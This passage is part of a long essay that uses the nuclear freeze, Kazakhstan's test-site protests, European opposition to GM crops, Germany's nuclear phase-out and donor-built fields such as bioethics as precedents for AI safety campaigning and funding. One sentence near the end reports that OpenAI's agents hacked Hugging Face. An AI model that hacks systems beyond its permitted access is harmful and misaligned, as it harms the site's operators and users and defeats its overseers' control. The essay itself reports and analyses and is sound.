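Gorbachev best explains the timing of the treaties. The freeze campaign was well past its peak by 1985, and Reagan, having been re-elected, could have ignored it. Wittner argues that Western peace activists had also influenced Gorbachev. Gorbachev said so himself in 1988, though he was talking to an American newspaper and had reason to be gracious. Some of the influence came through experts. In April 1985 Jeremy Stone, the head of an association of American scientists, told a Moscow audience that if both sides cut their missiles, Congress would lose interest in paying for a missile shield. Gorbachev still made limits on the shield a condition of any deal at his 1986 summit with Reagan, but a few months later he dropped that condition for the European missiles. The freeze campaign probably made Reagan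 more willing to negotiate and to sound sincere about it, but it is much harder to argue that there would have been no treaties without the campaign.

### Kazakhstan's protest against testing

The Soviet military had tested nuclear weapons near Semipalatinsk, in Kazakhstan, since 1949, above ground until 1963. In February 1989 radioactive gas escaped from underground tests, and Geiger counters in a nearby military settlement detected it. The poet Olzhas Suleimenov was supposed to read his work on television on 26 February, but used the time to call for a protest meeting. Two days later 5,000 people came to the Writers' Union and founded the Nevada-Semipalatinsk movement, named in solidarity with protesters at the American test site in Nevada. They soon collected more than a million signatures. Togzhan Kassenova points out that Gorbachev's political reforms had given them the opportunity to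 organize.

The movement combined mass protest with expert argument from the start. The Nevada-Semipalatinsk Antinuclear Movement's *Chronology of the Movement 1989-1990* (1990) lists a scientific conference, held at the movement's demand, where physicians and other specialists agreed that the site had to close. Suleimenov had a seat in the new Soviet parliament, and in October the foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, supported him there. The movement also worked with International Physicians for the Prevention of Nuclear War, which Abrams had helped to found and whose leaders included a prominent Soviet cardiologist. About 50,000 people rallied near the site in August, and Karaganda's coal miners threatened to strike unless the tests stopped.

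The last explosion at Semipalatinsk was on 19 October 1989. According to the Global Nonviolent Action Database's *Kazakhs stop nuclear testing*, Soviet officials admitted in December that the movement had led them to cancel 11 of the 18 tests planned for that year. Early in 1990 they offered to close the site by 1993 after 27 more tests. The activists refused, and the military never carried out those tests.

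This is stronger evidence of a movement's effect than anything in the freeze campaign, because the government had a schedule and gave its reason for abandoning it. But the movement's opponents were weaker than usual. Gorbachev had already stopped all Soviet tests for eighteen months from August 1985, partly on the advice of scientists and doctors, and by 1991 his government was collapsing. Kazakhstan's president, Nursultan Nazarbayev, formally closed the site that August. *Kazakhstan Marks 36 Years Since the Last Nuclear Test at the Polygon* (Sorbello and Fisk, 2025) reports that official accounts tend to give him the credit. But there had been no tests at the site for almost two years when he signed the order.

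In *Efficacy of AI Activism*, Charlie Harrison (2023) uses Kazakhstan to argue that protest helps experts working inside governments. Harrison's main example is the country's decision to give up the warheads it inherited from the Soviet Union, but American money and diplomacy probably mattered most in that decision. The campaign against the nuclear test site in Kazakhstan fits the argument better, because the protesters, scientists and sympathetic officials were all trying to change the same decision.

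### A demand people could vote on

Forsberg's proposal fit in one sentence, and people who had never heard of a multiple-warhead missile could vote on it. Because it applied equally to both countries, opponents found it hard to dismiss as surrender. Maar, in a later book that Cortright reviews, calls the freeze "at once both conservative and radical", since it required neither side to disarm first but would have stopped the whole arms race. A town meeting could decide its position in an evening, so local activists had something they could win long before Congress acted.

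A complete halt is also easier to check than a ceiling, because a single new missile or explosion breaks it and nobody has to count the rest. This advantage was greatest for tests, which shake the ground, and for large missiles, which satellites can photograph. Production inside factories was much harder to monitor, and the actor Charlton Heston said in advertisements in California that nobody could verify a freeze. In 1986 the NRDC, the law group that had sued over CFCs, arranged with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to place American seismometers near Semipalatinsk. The seismometers showed in practice that outsiders could monitor a test ban there.

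The freeze's simplicity attracted voters, but it also let politicians support the proposal without opposing new weapons. A member of Congress could vote for the resolution and then for the MX missile, and few constituents would follow the second vote as closely. This became easier when news coverage dropped sharply after 1983. California's campaign had spent about $2 million on advertising, and one activist complained that it had not built a network that could produce a hundred letters at short notice. In 1987 the national campaign merged with an older peace group.

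Some members of the freeze campaign kept lobbying for narrower goals. A parallel campaign helped cut the planned number of MX missiles from 200 to 50. Freeze activists also asked Congress to stop funding nuclear tests, and it did so in 1992, after Gorbachev had halted Soviet testing again. The United States had not resumed testing when the Kroc Institute reviewed the campaign in December 2025. The halt to testing, which was the part of Forsberg's demand that was easiest to check, lasted, but both countries had kept producing and deploying new weapons through the 1980s. By late 2025, New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals, was about to expire, and a coalition of peace groups and former officials had issued "a new call to halt and reverse the arms race".

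## Public opposition to genetically modified crops and nuclear power

Two movements against civilian technologies achieved more than the nuclear freeze campaign did, even though large companies expected to profit from both technologies. Campaigners kept genetically modified (GM) crops out of most European fields and supermarkets, and Germany closed its last nuclear power stations in April 2023. Both cases show that public opposition can hold back a valuable technology. They are awkward precedents, however, because many scientists think the campaigners overstated the danger. Germany also burned more coal after closing its reactors, and the extra coal burning probably killed thousands of people.

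### How Europe stopped approving GM crops

Scientists make a GM crop by changing its DNA directly, for example by giving maize a bacterial gene that produces a poison for caterpillars. Farmers began planting these crops widely in 1996, but organised European opposition to genetic engineering began about a decade earlier. In the mid-1980s the West German Greens and local residents fought a plan by the drug company Hoechst to make human insulin with modified bacteria near Frankfurt. Hoechst did not start production until 1998, though German diabetics could meanwhile buy imported insulin made in the same way. *From Streets to Suites*, a study of German drug companies, concludes that protest weakened the managers who favoured biotechnology and made investment in it look riskier, and that some firms moved money away from German projects.

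Most Europeans had hardly heard of genetically modified (GM) crops until three events brought them into the news. In March 1996, after years of assuring the public that beef was safe, British ministers admitted that people had probably caught a fatal brain disease by eating beef from cattle with "mad cow disease". Later that year, ships brought in American soya that Monsanto had modified to survive its own weedkiller. Exporters had mixed it with ordinary soya, so it went into processed food without a label. Then in February 1997, Scottish scientists announced that they had cloned a sheep, Dolly. The cattle disease and the cloning were unrelated to GM crops, but both made people more suspicious of official science and of tampering with nature. Between 1996 and 1999, opposition rose from 46% to 65% in France and from 33% to 51% in Britain.

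Groups that had spent years preparing could now find an audience. In Britain they tried to stop soya shipments, put their own labels on supermarket products and handed out leaflets at the doors, as Wallace (2017) of the campaign group GeneWatch recounts. Some activists tore up trial plots, which made field trials more expensive to guard, and the number of trials in Europe fell from 264 in 1997 to 56 in 2002. Newspapers ran their own campaigns. Monsanto had not expected any of this. In The Conversation's *GM foods*, a scientist who supports the technology recalls asking someone from the company why it let itself become the villain and being told, "It never occurred to us that anybody would be interested in plant breeding."

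British supermarkets gave way before the government did. Iceland, a frozen-food chain, announced in March 1998 that it would remove GM ingredients from its own-brand products. Marks & Spencer and Sainsbury's followed in early 1999, and Tesco and the food manufacturer Unilever soon after. In *Malcolm Walker Retail Week Columns* (2019), Iceland's founder, who is not a neutral source, claims credit for keeping British food almost free of GM ingredients ever since. But the change was also cheap. The Independent reported that only a little over 150 of Tesco's 20,000 own-label products contained modified soya or maize. Marks & Spencer told a House of Lords inquiry that its customers had demanded the ban, but only a small percentage had. According to The Conversation's *Whatever happened to bans on GM produce in British supermarkets*, even fewer had asked for GM food, so a shop lost nothing by dropping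 it.

The sociologist Rachel Schurman argues in *Fighting "frankenfoods"* that the structure of the food industry was a primary reason the movement succeeded. A few chains sold most British groceries, many under their own brands, so shoppers knew whom to blame for an ingredient and the chains could order their suppliers to remove it. Schurman and Munro point out in *Targeting capital* that a similar movement in the United States had a negligible impact at the time. Good organising was therefore not enough without companies that were easy to pressure.

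National governments also blocked GM crops. Austria banned a GM maize in 1997 although the European Union (EU) had approved it, and 1.2 million Austrians signed a petition against the technology that spring. Wüger (2006), in *Biotech Products WTO Panel Report*, explains how a few governments could stop approvals for the whole EU. A company applied to one country, and if another objected, the European Commission drafted a decision for the member states to vote on. In June 1999 Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg declared that they would take steps to suspend new approvals until the EU had rules for labelling and tracing GM products. Together they held 30 of the 87 votes in the Council of Ministers, and 26 were enough to block a decision. The Commission could still have approved a crop itself when the ministers failed to agree, but it did not. Other applications stalled because governments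 kept asking for more information, or because a country withheld the final signature.

The EU approved no new genetically modified (GM) crops between October 1998 and 2004. No law imposed this moratorium, and the EU denied throughout that it had suspended approvals. The United States, Canada and Argentina complained to the World Trade Organization (WTO), which ruled in 2006 that a general moratorium had been in place from June 1999 to August 2003 and had caused undue delay. The WTO panel also found that national bans on crops the EU had already approved were not based on proper risk assessments. It did not rule on whether GM food was safe. According to ASIL's *The WTO Panel on the EC-Biotech Dispute Releases Its Final Report*, the panel avoided that question by treating the moratorium as a matter of procedure.

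CORDIS's *WTO reiterates ruling against EU's defacto GM moratorium* reports that the Commission called the ruling obsolete, because by then the labelling rules were in force and approvals had resumed. European farmers still grew GM crops on fewer than 100,000 hectares in 2018, against more than 70 million in the United States. The movement succeeded against products that shoppers could see, but it failed to keep GM soya out of animal feed, where they could not see it. Europe imports large amounts of this soya because keeping ordinary soya separate costs too much.

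### What helped the campaign, and whether AI campaigners have it

Harrison studied the GM protests much more closely than any other case in a wider survey of protest against technology, spending 70 to 80 hours on the literature and questioning six historians. Harrison's estimate, which is a judgement rather than a measurement, is that protest raised the chance of the moratorium by 30 to 50 percentage points. The failure of the American campaign suggests that much of the effect depended on local conditions. Harrison names several in Europe: the public was already uneasy about the technology, Green parties sat in several governments, and the campaign united environmentalists with farmers, consumer groups and churches. Campaigners also had many places to apply pressure, since one country could act without waiting for the others. Once several had acted, the companies faced different rules in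 different countries and came to prefer a single strict rule.

The similarity to AI that most interested Harrison is that people turned against GM crops before the crops had harmed anyone. This partly answers the question raised by Ord's comparison with the bomb, whether people will protest against a new technology before a first disaster. They will, but Europeans had just lived through an unrelated food disaster that made them distrust the same officials. AI also resembles GM crops in that a few powerful companies expect to make a fortune from it, and small protests against it have attracted a lot of press coverage.

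The differences between GM crops and AI mostly make things harder for AI campaigners. Shoppers gained almost nothing from GM soya, whereas huge numbers of people use AI because they find it helpful. A supermarket could replace one ingredient, but AI has so many uses that a boycott is difficult to organise. European governments did not fear that a rival growing GM maize would overtake them, while the United States and China treat AI as a race. Harrison noted in 2023 that no party in power wanted a pause. A more hopeful comparison from that year, that biotechnology companies had probably lobbied harder than AI companies were, is badly out of date.

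### Germany's long argument over nuclear power

German opposition to nuclear power began with local fights over individual sites. In 1975 farmers, winegrowers and students occupied the site of a planned reactor at Wyhl, near the French border, and the reactor was never built. Veterans of such protests helped found the Green Party in 1980. In 1986 the accident at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, spread radioactive fallout over much of Germany, and the Social Democrats, who had supported nuclear power in government, turned against it. Money also mattered. Electricity companies had stopped ordering reactors by the early 1980s, and in 1989 they abandoned a plant for reprocessing nuclear fuel at Wackersdorf, in Bavaria, after years of violent protest there and a cheaper offer from France to do the reprocessing.

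The movement gained a share of national power in 1998, when the Greens formed a coalition with the Social Democrats. Their government banned new reactors and negotiated a gradual phase-out of existing ones with the power companies. Angela Merkel's centre-right coalition kept the phase-out in principle but in 2010 extended the reactors' lives into the 2030s. On 11 March 2011 a tsunami wrecked the Fukushima plant in Japan. Within days Merkel suspended the extension and took the oldest reactors offline, and in the following weeks about 250,000 people demonstrated against nuclear power. At the end of March her party lost Baden-Württemberg, a rich state it had governed for almost sixty years, to a coalition led by a Green. In June parliament voted by 513 to 79 to close every reactor by the end of 2022. The government later let the last three run a few months longer because of the energy crisis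 after Russia's invasion of Ukraine.

Harrison estimates that protest contributed 10 to 30 percentage points, based on only a few hours' research on this case. That seems too low if it is meant to cover the whole movement. France and Britain also heard the news from Fukushima, but they kept their reactors. Germany differed because it had a party that had grown out of earlier protests and could take votes from Merkel two weeks after the accident. On their own, the marches of March 2011 may well have added as little as Harrison estimates.

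The four companies that owned the reactors also had less reason to resist closing them than it appears. They owned many coal and gas plants too, and these earned more once the reactors closed. A tax on nuclear fuel would have taken much of the profit from running the reactors longer.

### Counting the cost

Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2020), in *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out*, tried to estimate what would have happened in Germany without the reactor closures. Wind and solar power were growing quickly and fuel prices were changing, so they could not isolate the effect of the closures by comparing the years before and after 2011. They trained a machine-learning model on hourly records of demand, weather, prices and power-plant output to predict how much each plant would produce in given conditions. They then ran the model twice for 2011 to 2017, once with the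 reactors closed and once with them still running, and treated the difference as the effect of the phase-out.

Ten reactors closed in that period. In an average year Germany lost 53 terawatt-hours of nuclear electricity, of which hard coal replaced 28.5, imports about 10 and gas about 8. The extra burning released 36 million tonnes more carbon dioxide a year. It also released sulphur dioxide, nitrogen oxides and fine particles, which Jarvis and the others estimate killed about 1,100 people annually. They priced each death at $7.9 million, a standard figure for what people will pay to reduce their risk of dying, and each tonne of carbon dioxide at $50. In billions of dollars a year, the sum is roughly

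8.7 (deaths) + 0.2 (illness) + 1.8 (climate) + 1.6 (dearer electricity production) − 0.2 (less nuclear waste and accident risk) ≈ 12

Deaths account for most of the total cost and are its least certain part. When the three economists instead used readings from air monitors near the power plants and counted only people living within 20 kilometres, the cost of the deaths was $4.3 billion, which implies about half as many deaths. Valuing each death at $3 million lowers the total cost to $6.4 billion. In the final version of the study, Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2022) put the cost at €3 billion to €8 billion a year, well below the often-quoted $12 billion. Campaigners for nuclear power give higher estimates. WePlanet's *The German Nuclear Phase-Out* (2026) estimates 24,000 early deaths by March 2026, more than even 1,100 a year would produce.

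A supporter of the phase-out could defend it as insurance against a catastrophe, and the 2020 version tests this argument. Closing the reactors about ten years early would cost some $250 billion by 2032, and the highest estimate of the cost of Fukushima is $750 billion. The phase-out would therefore break even only if Germany otherwise had a one-in-three chance of such an accident in those years. One published estimate gives a 50% chance of an accident that bad every 60 to 150 years among all the world's reactors. Germany had under 4% of them, which implies a chance of about 1% at most of a German accident in the phase-out years. Even at €3 billion a year, the bottom of the published range, the phase-out would pay for itself only if a German accident cost about ten times as much as Fukushima.

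Germany's nuclear closures of 2011 look like a serious mistake, at least while there were coal plants that could have been closed first. The overall effect of the anti-nuclear movement is less clear. The coalition that agreed to the first phase-out also guaranteed high prices for solar power in 2000, and German demand then helped to make solar panels cheap around the world. That benefit is missing from a study that begins in 2010. The study's closest scenario, in which the phase-out sped up German investment in renewables, lowers the estimated cost from $12.2 billion to $10.4 billion.

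Germans were slow to turn against the nuclear phase-out. In 2015, 81% still favoured it, but by the time the last reactors closed, a poll for the broadcaster ARD found 59% against closing them. In June 2026 a group of former plant managers told the government that a restart was feasible, according to the industry news service World Nuclear News (*Former managers call for restart of German nuclear power plants*, 2026). But the owners had already begun to dismantle the plants.

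### The movements' defence

The evidence on GM food is clearer than that on nuclear power. In 2016 the US National Academies of Sciences reviewed hundreds of studies and found no sign that the GM crops then on sale were riskier to eat than conventional ones. The food scare did little harm to Europeans, who had plenty of other food, but it may have done more to poorer people. During a severe food shortage in 2002, Zambia's government turned away American GM maize, partly because it feared health risks and the loss of exports to Europe.

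Campaigners such as Patrick Holden, the director of the Soil Association, an organic farming charity, objected that GM crops carried "too many unquantifiable risks". This was a reasonable concern in the late 1990s, because few long-term studies existed, modified plants can spread their genes to wild relatives, and the government had just been wrong about the safety of beef. Some of the worry about wildlife also proved justified. In 2003, British scientists who had tested GM crops on working farms reported that fields of GM beet and oilseed rape had fewer weeds and insects than ordinary fields, though GM maize had more. Uncertainty is a good argument for waiting and testing, but the argument weakens as results come in, and most of the opposition stayed just as strong.

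The complaint about consent does not depend on the crops being dangerous. Farmers Weekly's *Soil Association challenges supermarkets to ban GM foods* quotes Holden as saying that consumers were joining "a genetic experiment without their permission". Farmers Weekly's *Iceland non-GM stance 'anti-British'* (1999) reports that the chairman of the supermarket Iceland told a parliamentary committee that the head of the government's advisory committee on new foods had called it wrong to give consumers the choice. If so, the regulators did much to create their own opposition. Shoppers had been willing to buy GM tomato purée from 1996, when it was clearly labelled, sold beside the ordinary kind and 18% cheaper. But the complaint about consent supports labelling rather than a ban, which takes the choice away from everyone. The complaint is weaker still against nuclear power, because people who live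 downwind of a coal plant did not all agree to the risk any more than people who live near a reactor did.

Many campaigners objected chiefly to corporate control. Monsanto patented its seeds and sold them together with the weedkiller they could survive, and *Sustainable Development as Ecological Modernisation* describes how GM crops became a symbol of an economic policy that many Europeans disliked. Scientists cannot answer that objection with feeding trials, which only test whether a crop is safe to eat. Strict regulation may even have increased corporate control, because large companies can pay for a long and unpredictable approval process, while university researchers and small seed firms usually cannot.

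### Tying pressure to evidence

The psychologist Geoffrey Miller, who broadly supports both technologies, replied to Harrison that activists should separate a movement's goals from its strategies and learn from effective campaigns even when they were wrong. This is sound advice, but several of the things that made these campaigns effective had little to do with whether they were right. A cattle disease and the cloning of a sheep helped turn Europeans against genetically modified soya, and a tsunami in Japan led Germany to close reactors in landlocked Bavaria. Activists who succeed this way learn that the public was ready to act, but they don't learn whether the danger is real.

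Harrison advises AI campaigners to talk less about probabilities and more about injustice, and to name the companies responsible, because anger moves people in a way that abstract risk does not. The GM campaign supports this advice but also shows its drawback. People who have spent years calling a company "Monsatan" will find it hard to accept that one of its products is safe. This problem is less likely with complaints that remain true however large or small the risk turns out to be, such as the complaint about unlabelled soya.

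Campaigners can also say in advance what would satisfy them. The five governments that blocked GM crop approvals in 1999 asked for labelling and tracing rules, and approvals resumed after the EU adopted them. The supermarkets set no such condition and have kept their policy despite two decades of reassuring evidence. For AI, campaigners could demand that a developer halt training until it passes a particular safety test, rather than permanently, so that evidence can affect whether training resumes.

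Campaigners seldom ask what will replace the technology they stop. Germany decided in 2011 to close its nuclear reactors, but only in 2020 did it set a final date for coal, 2038. In AI, a campaign that stops only the most cautious developer could leave people in more danger if a less careful company or a rival country takes its place.

A movement can revise its views even on its founding cause. In 2022 the Finnish Greens, who had twice left government over new reactors, voted to support nuclear power as a way to cut emissions.

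## Academic fields and ideas built with donors' money

Effective altruists have put far more money into building a research field than into protest. In 2016 very few people studied catastrophic risks from AI, and Open Philanthropy wanted to know how donors had helped other small fields grow. Muehlhauser reviewed the histories of bioethics, free-market economics and several other fields, and published the results in 2017.

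He chose cases that resembled AI risk research as it stood in mid-2016 and that had good written histories. The second criterion favours successes, because few people write the history of a field that failed. Bioethics is the only case he studied fairly thoroughly. He calls the other studies quick and impressionistic, and warns that his conclusions from them are even more likely to be wrong. He wanted to spend less than ten hours on the conservative legal movement.

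His main conclusion was that donors have already tried most of the obvious ways to build a field, such as paying for workshops, fellowships, professorships and research centres, and that these often work. His typical case is geriatrics, the medical care of old people. By 2012 the John A. Hartford Foundation had made 560 grants worth $451 million to build up the specialty in the United States. Some of the projects disappointed, but he has little doubt that geriatrics would have grown much more slowly without them.

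### Bioethics

Until the 1960s American doctors settled questions of medical ethics among themselves. Heart transplants and other new treatments then raised questions that most doctors regarded as a distraction from practising medicine. In 1972 the press revealed that government researchers in Tuskegee, Alabama, had left hundreds of Black men with syphilis untreated for decades. By then some philosophers and theologians were studying such problems full-time and calling themselves bioethicists.

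Donors gave bioethicists somewhere to work. Rockefeller money helped to start the Hastings Center in 1969, and its journal soon led the field. The Kennedy Foundation paid for the Kennedy Institute at Georgetown University in 1971, which had 20 full-time scholars within three years. So when Congress set up a commission on research ethics in 1974, it had experts to call on. Tom Beauchamp of the Kennedy Institute was the main author of the commission's Belmont Report, which still guides American rules on human experiments. He also co-wrote the field's standard textbook. In 1972, none of the 94 medical schools that answered a survey required a course in medical ethics, but by 1984, 84% of medical schools did.

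Muehlhauser estimates that donors spent $10 million to $20 million building bioethics from the late 1960s through the 1970s. He thinks the field would have grown much more slowly without them, but also that they "got lucky" in how much it achieved. He finds the historian Robert Baker's explanation of that luck the most convincing. According to Baker, the American Medical Association had left each doctor to interpret its ethical principles since 1903, so it had no authoritative positions to offer when judges and legislators wanted some. Dutch and British medical societies had kept their authority, so when the Dutch authorities had to decide about euthanasia, or the British health service about rationing kidney dialysis, they dealt with doctors, and bioethicists remained minor figures.

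The new treatments reached all three countries, so they cannot explain the difference by themselves. But American foundations were also unusually rich, so Baker's comparison does not separate the effect of the doctors' neglect from that of the donors' money. It is also unclear whether the money did good. Early bioethicists were more cautious than doctors about new medical techniques and less willing to weigh costs against benefits, and people still disagree about whether their influence improved medicine.

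### Hayek's long campaign

Neoliberalism here means the intellectual movement that revived nineteenth-century ideas about free markets and limited government when most governments were moving towards central planning. In 1938, 26 thinkers met to discuss a book by the American journalist Walter Lippmann, and one of them coined the name. In 1947 the economist Friedrich Hayek founded the Mont Pèlerin Society to continue the work.

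Hayek persuaded donors and colleagues to cultivate sympathetic scholars over decades, along with the journalists and think-tank analysts who spread scholars' ideas, rather than aim at the next election. He also urged them to be as willing as socialists were to describe a utopia. For about 25 years this produced books and professors but few changes in policy. Then, in the 1970s, the system of fixed exchange rates collapsed, and inflation and unemployment rose together, a problem the dominant Keynesian economics seemed unable to cure. Neoliberals had an alternative ready, and by the end of 1980 Margaret Thatcher and Ronald Reagan had won elections on versions of it. Milton Friedman, another leading member of the movement, later wrote that what governments do in a crisis depends on "the ideas that are lying around". Many people blamed neoliberalism for the financial crash of 2008, but no rival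 was as well prepared, and it kept much of its influence.

Muehlhauser suspects that this familiar story leaves out the biggest cause. Neoliberal policies tend to benefit large companies and rich people, who are unusually able to fund the spread of ideas and did so aggressively from the 1970s. If that is why neoliberalism won, Hayek's strategy may work less well for a movement whose ideas do not benefit anyone so rich. This objection is serious, but companies had disliked taxes and regulation in the 1950s too, so their interests explain the movement's strength better than its timing. Environmentalists succeeded on many small donations while hindering big business. But they did not follow Hayek's strategy, so their success shows only that a cause can succeed without wealthy backers.

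### Conservative lawyers criticise themselves

American conservatives spent millions of dollars on legal activism in the 1970s and got little for it. They set up regional law firms to oppose liberal groups such as the NRDC, and relied on local businesses for support. But the businesses abandoned their free-market principles whenever government intervention suited them. In 1980 Michael Horowitz wrote a report for the Scaife Foundation, a conservative donor, that criticised almost the whole effort. He wanted the firms to specialise by issue, move close to Washington and depend less on business. He also wanted conservatives to compete for idealistic students at universities, and to stop funding work that was easy to count but achieved little, such as filing briefs in other people's cases.

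Many foundations stopped funding what Horowitz had criticised. Two firms that took the new approach, founded in 1989 and 1991, brought important cases to the Supreme Court and won some. Donors also backed the Federalist Society, which conservative students had started in the early 1980s because they felt isolated at liberal law schools. It held debates and introduced conservative lawyers to one another. The five justices who voted to overturn *Roe v. Wade* in 2022 all had ties to the society.

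One part of the movement was already succeeding before Horowitz's report. Henry Manne, a law professor, ran seminars that taught economics to judges, and by 1990, 40% of federal judges had attended one. Muehlhauser relies mostly on a history by the political scientist Steven Teles, who points out that judges came because the seminars were interesting. The seminars also created a network, but Teles doubts they would have worked if creating one had been their direct aim.

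Teles thinks others should copy the conservatives' honesty about their failures, but not their organisations, which suited their particular problems. He also found that their donors mostly relied on their own judgement of people and tolerated vague, distant goals, which is not how effective altruists usually like to give. But politics also helped the change of strategy, because Republicans held the presidency for twelve years from 1981 and gave conservative lawyers jobs and judgeships that no foundation could offer.

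### Cryonics and molecular nanotechnology

Two of the fields that Muehlhauser studied, cryonics and molecular nanotechnology, hardly grew. Cryonics companies preserve people at low temperatures after death in the hope that future medicine can revive them, but they had preserved only about 250 people in the fifty years before his report. Molecular nanotechnology was the idea of Eric Drexler, an American engineer whose 1986 book *Engines of Creation* described tiny "assemblers" that would build almost anything atom by atom.

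Advocates of both ideas sought publicity before they had done much technical work, and they dismissed the established scientists whose fields were closest to theirs. Those scientists resented the attention, and some wrongly believed it had brought in a lot of money. They responded by shutting the newcomers out. According to a history by a cryonicist, who may be biased, biologists who study the effects of cold changed their society's rules to keep cryonicists from joining, and threatened to boycott the only supplier of suitable storage vessels. The chemist Richard Smalley, a Nobel laureate, argued in 2003 that assemblers could not work. The US government's nanotechnology programme mainly funded chemistry and materials science and largely left Drexler out.

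Muehlhauser stresses that he is very unsure whether any of this behaviour made much difference. Both fields may have stayed small simply because their central claims are doubtful.

Ben Snodin and Megan Kinniment later compared ten fields that each set out to develop a technology. They call a field self-sustaining once it can attract money and expertise without relying on one small group of people or funders. Eight had reached that point, after a median of 18 years. The exceptions were Drexler's field and a programme to reverse ageing. Both had met resistance from mainstream scientists, and neither had early prototypes. This does not settle Muehlhauser's doubt, because a lack of prototypes is a good reason for scientists to resist. Two failures are also a very small sample, and Snodin and Kinniment usually spent only 10 to 20 hours gathering data on each field.

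### From outsiders to the main conferences

AI safety research started much like nanotechnology. Its early advocates wrote blogs and popular books before they had any advanced systems to experiment on, and some openly scorned academic AI research. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* was a bestseller in 2014. The next year Andrew Ng, a leading machine-learning researcher, compared worrying about killer robots to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Drexler later worked at Bostrom's institute in Oxford.

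But mainstream researchers soon accepted the field. In 2016 a group from Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which treated the subject as ordinary engineering, with examples such as a cleaning robot that knocks over a vase. Language models then gave researchers real systems to test. In *Whose Safety?*, Silva (2026) used a language model to classify the abstracts of 69,290 papers from ten leading conferences. Safety papers rose from 0.5% of the total in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025, slightly above the share for AI ethics, which covers harms such as discrimination and loss of privacy. About 97% of the safety papers appeared at mainstream conferences.

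The history of AI safety supports Muehlhauser's doubt about the nanotechnology story. The field made similar early mistakes but grew anyway once people could see the problems in working systems. Better manners may have helped, but the more polite researchers also had more evidence of those problems to show people.

Mainstream conferences accepted a somewhat different field from the one donors set out to build. Almost three-quarters of the safety papers deal with interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), attacks that test a model's defences, or training models to behave as intended. Silva found only 28 papers, 1.3% of the total, on dangerous capabilities, scheming, biological risk and keeping control of untrustworthy models. That count understates the work on these subjects, because companies and non-profits publish much of it on their own websites. Silva, a critic of the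 field, is more concerned that none of the 2,182 safety papers mentions Black communities in its abstract, though many studies have found that AI systems harm these communities.

Relations between AI safety and AI ethics are cool, but they don't much resemble the feud over nanotechnology. *Mind the Gap!* (2025) analysed 6,442 papers and found that over 80% of collaborations stay within one of the two fields. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) found that 95.4% of papers do not engage with the other field. Open attacks are rare and come mostly from the ethics side. Ethics researchers do not control who publishes at the main conferences or who gets hired, so they could not exclude safety researchers the way cryobiologists excluded cryonicists.

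### How much the donors did

AI safety has followed bioethics most closely in its use of money, but on a much larger scale. Coefficient Giving committed $352 million in August 2026 alone, at least twice what donors spent on founding bioethics, even after adjusting for inflation. It gave $160 million to Resolution, a new organisation for alignment research, and $10 million towards an institute where leading mathematicians will work on AI safety. It approved the institute's grant 12 days after the first conversation. It also funds MATS, a training programme with about 100 scholars a year. Berger cites the programme's own figure that more than 80% of its alumni now work full-time in AI safety and security.

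*AI safety field growth analysis 2025* estimates that the number of people working full-time on AI safety rose from about 400 in 2022 to 1,100 in 2025. Commenters objected that the count leaves out many academics who work on safety without using the label. About 135 of the 1,100 worked for government bodies in Britain, the European Union and the United States. Governments needed people who understood the risks, and donors had been training some for years, much as the Kennedy Institute had scholars ready for Congress. Companies have turned to them for help too. After OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, the chief scientist of the donor-funded group Redwood Research helped to investigate.

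Donors probably deserve less credit for the surge in conference papers. The number of safety papers rose from 160 in 2023 to 580 in 2024, just after ChatGPT made language models a big business. Companies want models that follow instructions and resist misuse, so they would have paid for much of this research anyway. They have less reason to pay outsiders to investigate their accidents, so donors' money has probably made more difference there.

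By Snodin and Kinniment's definition, the commercially useful part of AI safety is already self-sustaining, while the rest still depends on a few donors. The figures in the *AI safety funder bulletin* imply that Coefficient Giving supplied nearly three-quarters of the donations listed for 2025 and will supply a little over half of those for 2026. Some groups now have several backers. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) names five main supporters of one research group, though one of them, a Georgetown policy centre, began with Open Philanthropy's money.

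### Money from the companies under study

Most of the new money comes from AI. Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November 2026 at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, according to KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall*. The company has promised 5% of its shares to a charitable fund, which would be worth about $75 billion at that price, and its seven founders say they will give away 80% of their own. The OpenAI Foundation owns 26% of OpenAI, according to Olson (2026), *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy*. The *AI safety funder bulletin* forecasts that the foundation will give $250 million to AI safety this year, up from nothing in 2025. Tallinn, who wants legal limits on AI development, expects his fund to give about $30 million.

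AI safety's funding is therefore becoming more like neoliberalism's, with backers whose wealth depends on the industry that AI safety researchers study. Transluce, which evaluates AI systems, discloses in its *Independence and Transparency Policy* that 32% of its 2025 revenue came from Anthropic employees and 6% from OpenAI employees. The donations were unrestricted, and Transluce refuses any money that gives a funder control over its findings. Bak-Coleman (2026) nevertheless argues in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* that evaluators are too closely tied to the industry and to effective altruist donors to count as independent.

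Donors can influence the field without interfering with anyone's results. If they mostly favor research that makes AI safer to sell, groups that do such research will grow faster than groups that want companies to stop building more powerful systems. Horowitz had warned conservatives about a similar problem with their business donors, who supported the free market only while it suited them. Some of the new donors may well be different, since many Anthropic employees joined because they were worried about AI. But nobody has yet seen how they would give if a safety proposal threatened the value of their shares.

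The money could also disappear quickly. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, asks how much of the field's funding would survive an 80% fall in the value of the leading AI companies, and suspects that Moskovitz and Tallinn have also invested heavily in AI. One commenter thought this might be fine, because safety funding would matter much less if AI had stalled. But share prices can crash while the technology keeps improving, as internet companies' shares did in 2000, and the field would then lose its donors while it still needed them.

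## Campaigns over advanced AI, 2023 to 2026

Until recently, few people outside AI safety campaigned over advanced AI. In 2026 trade unions, religious groups and climate activists joined in, candidates ran advertisements about AI, and a majority of Americans told pollsters that it was developing too fast. The protests have still stayed very small.

### Letters, laws and hunger strikes

The first appeals came from experts. In March 2023, four months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on dangers from powerful technologies, published an open letter asking laboratories to stop training systems stronger than GPT-4 for at least six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no laboratory stopped. In May, the Center for AI Safety, a research group in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from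 AI should be a global priority. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed the statement, which contained no specific demands.

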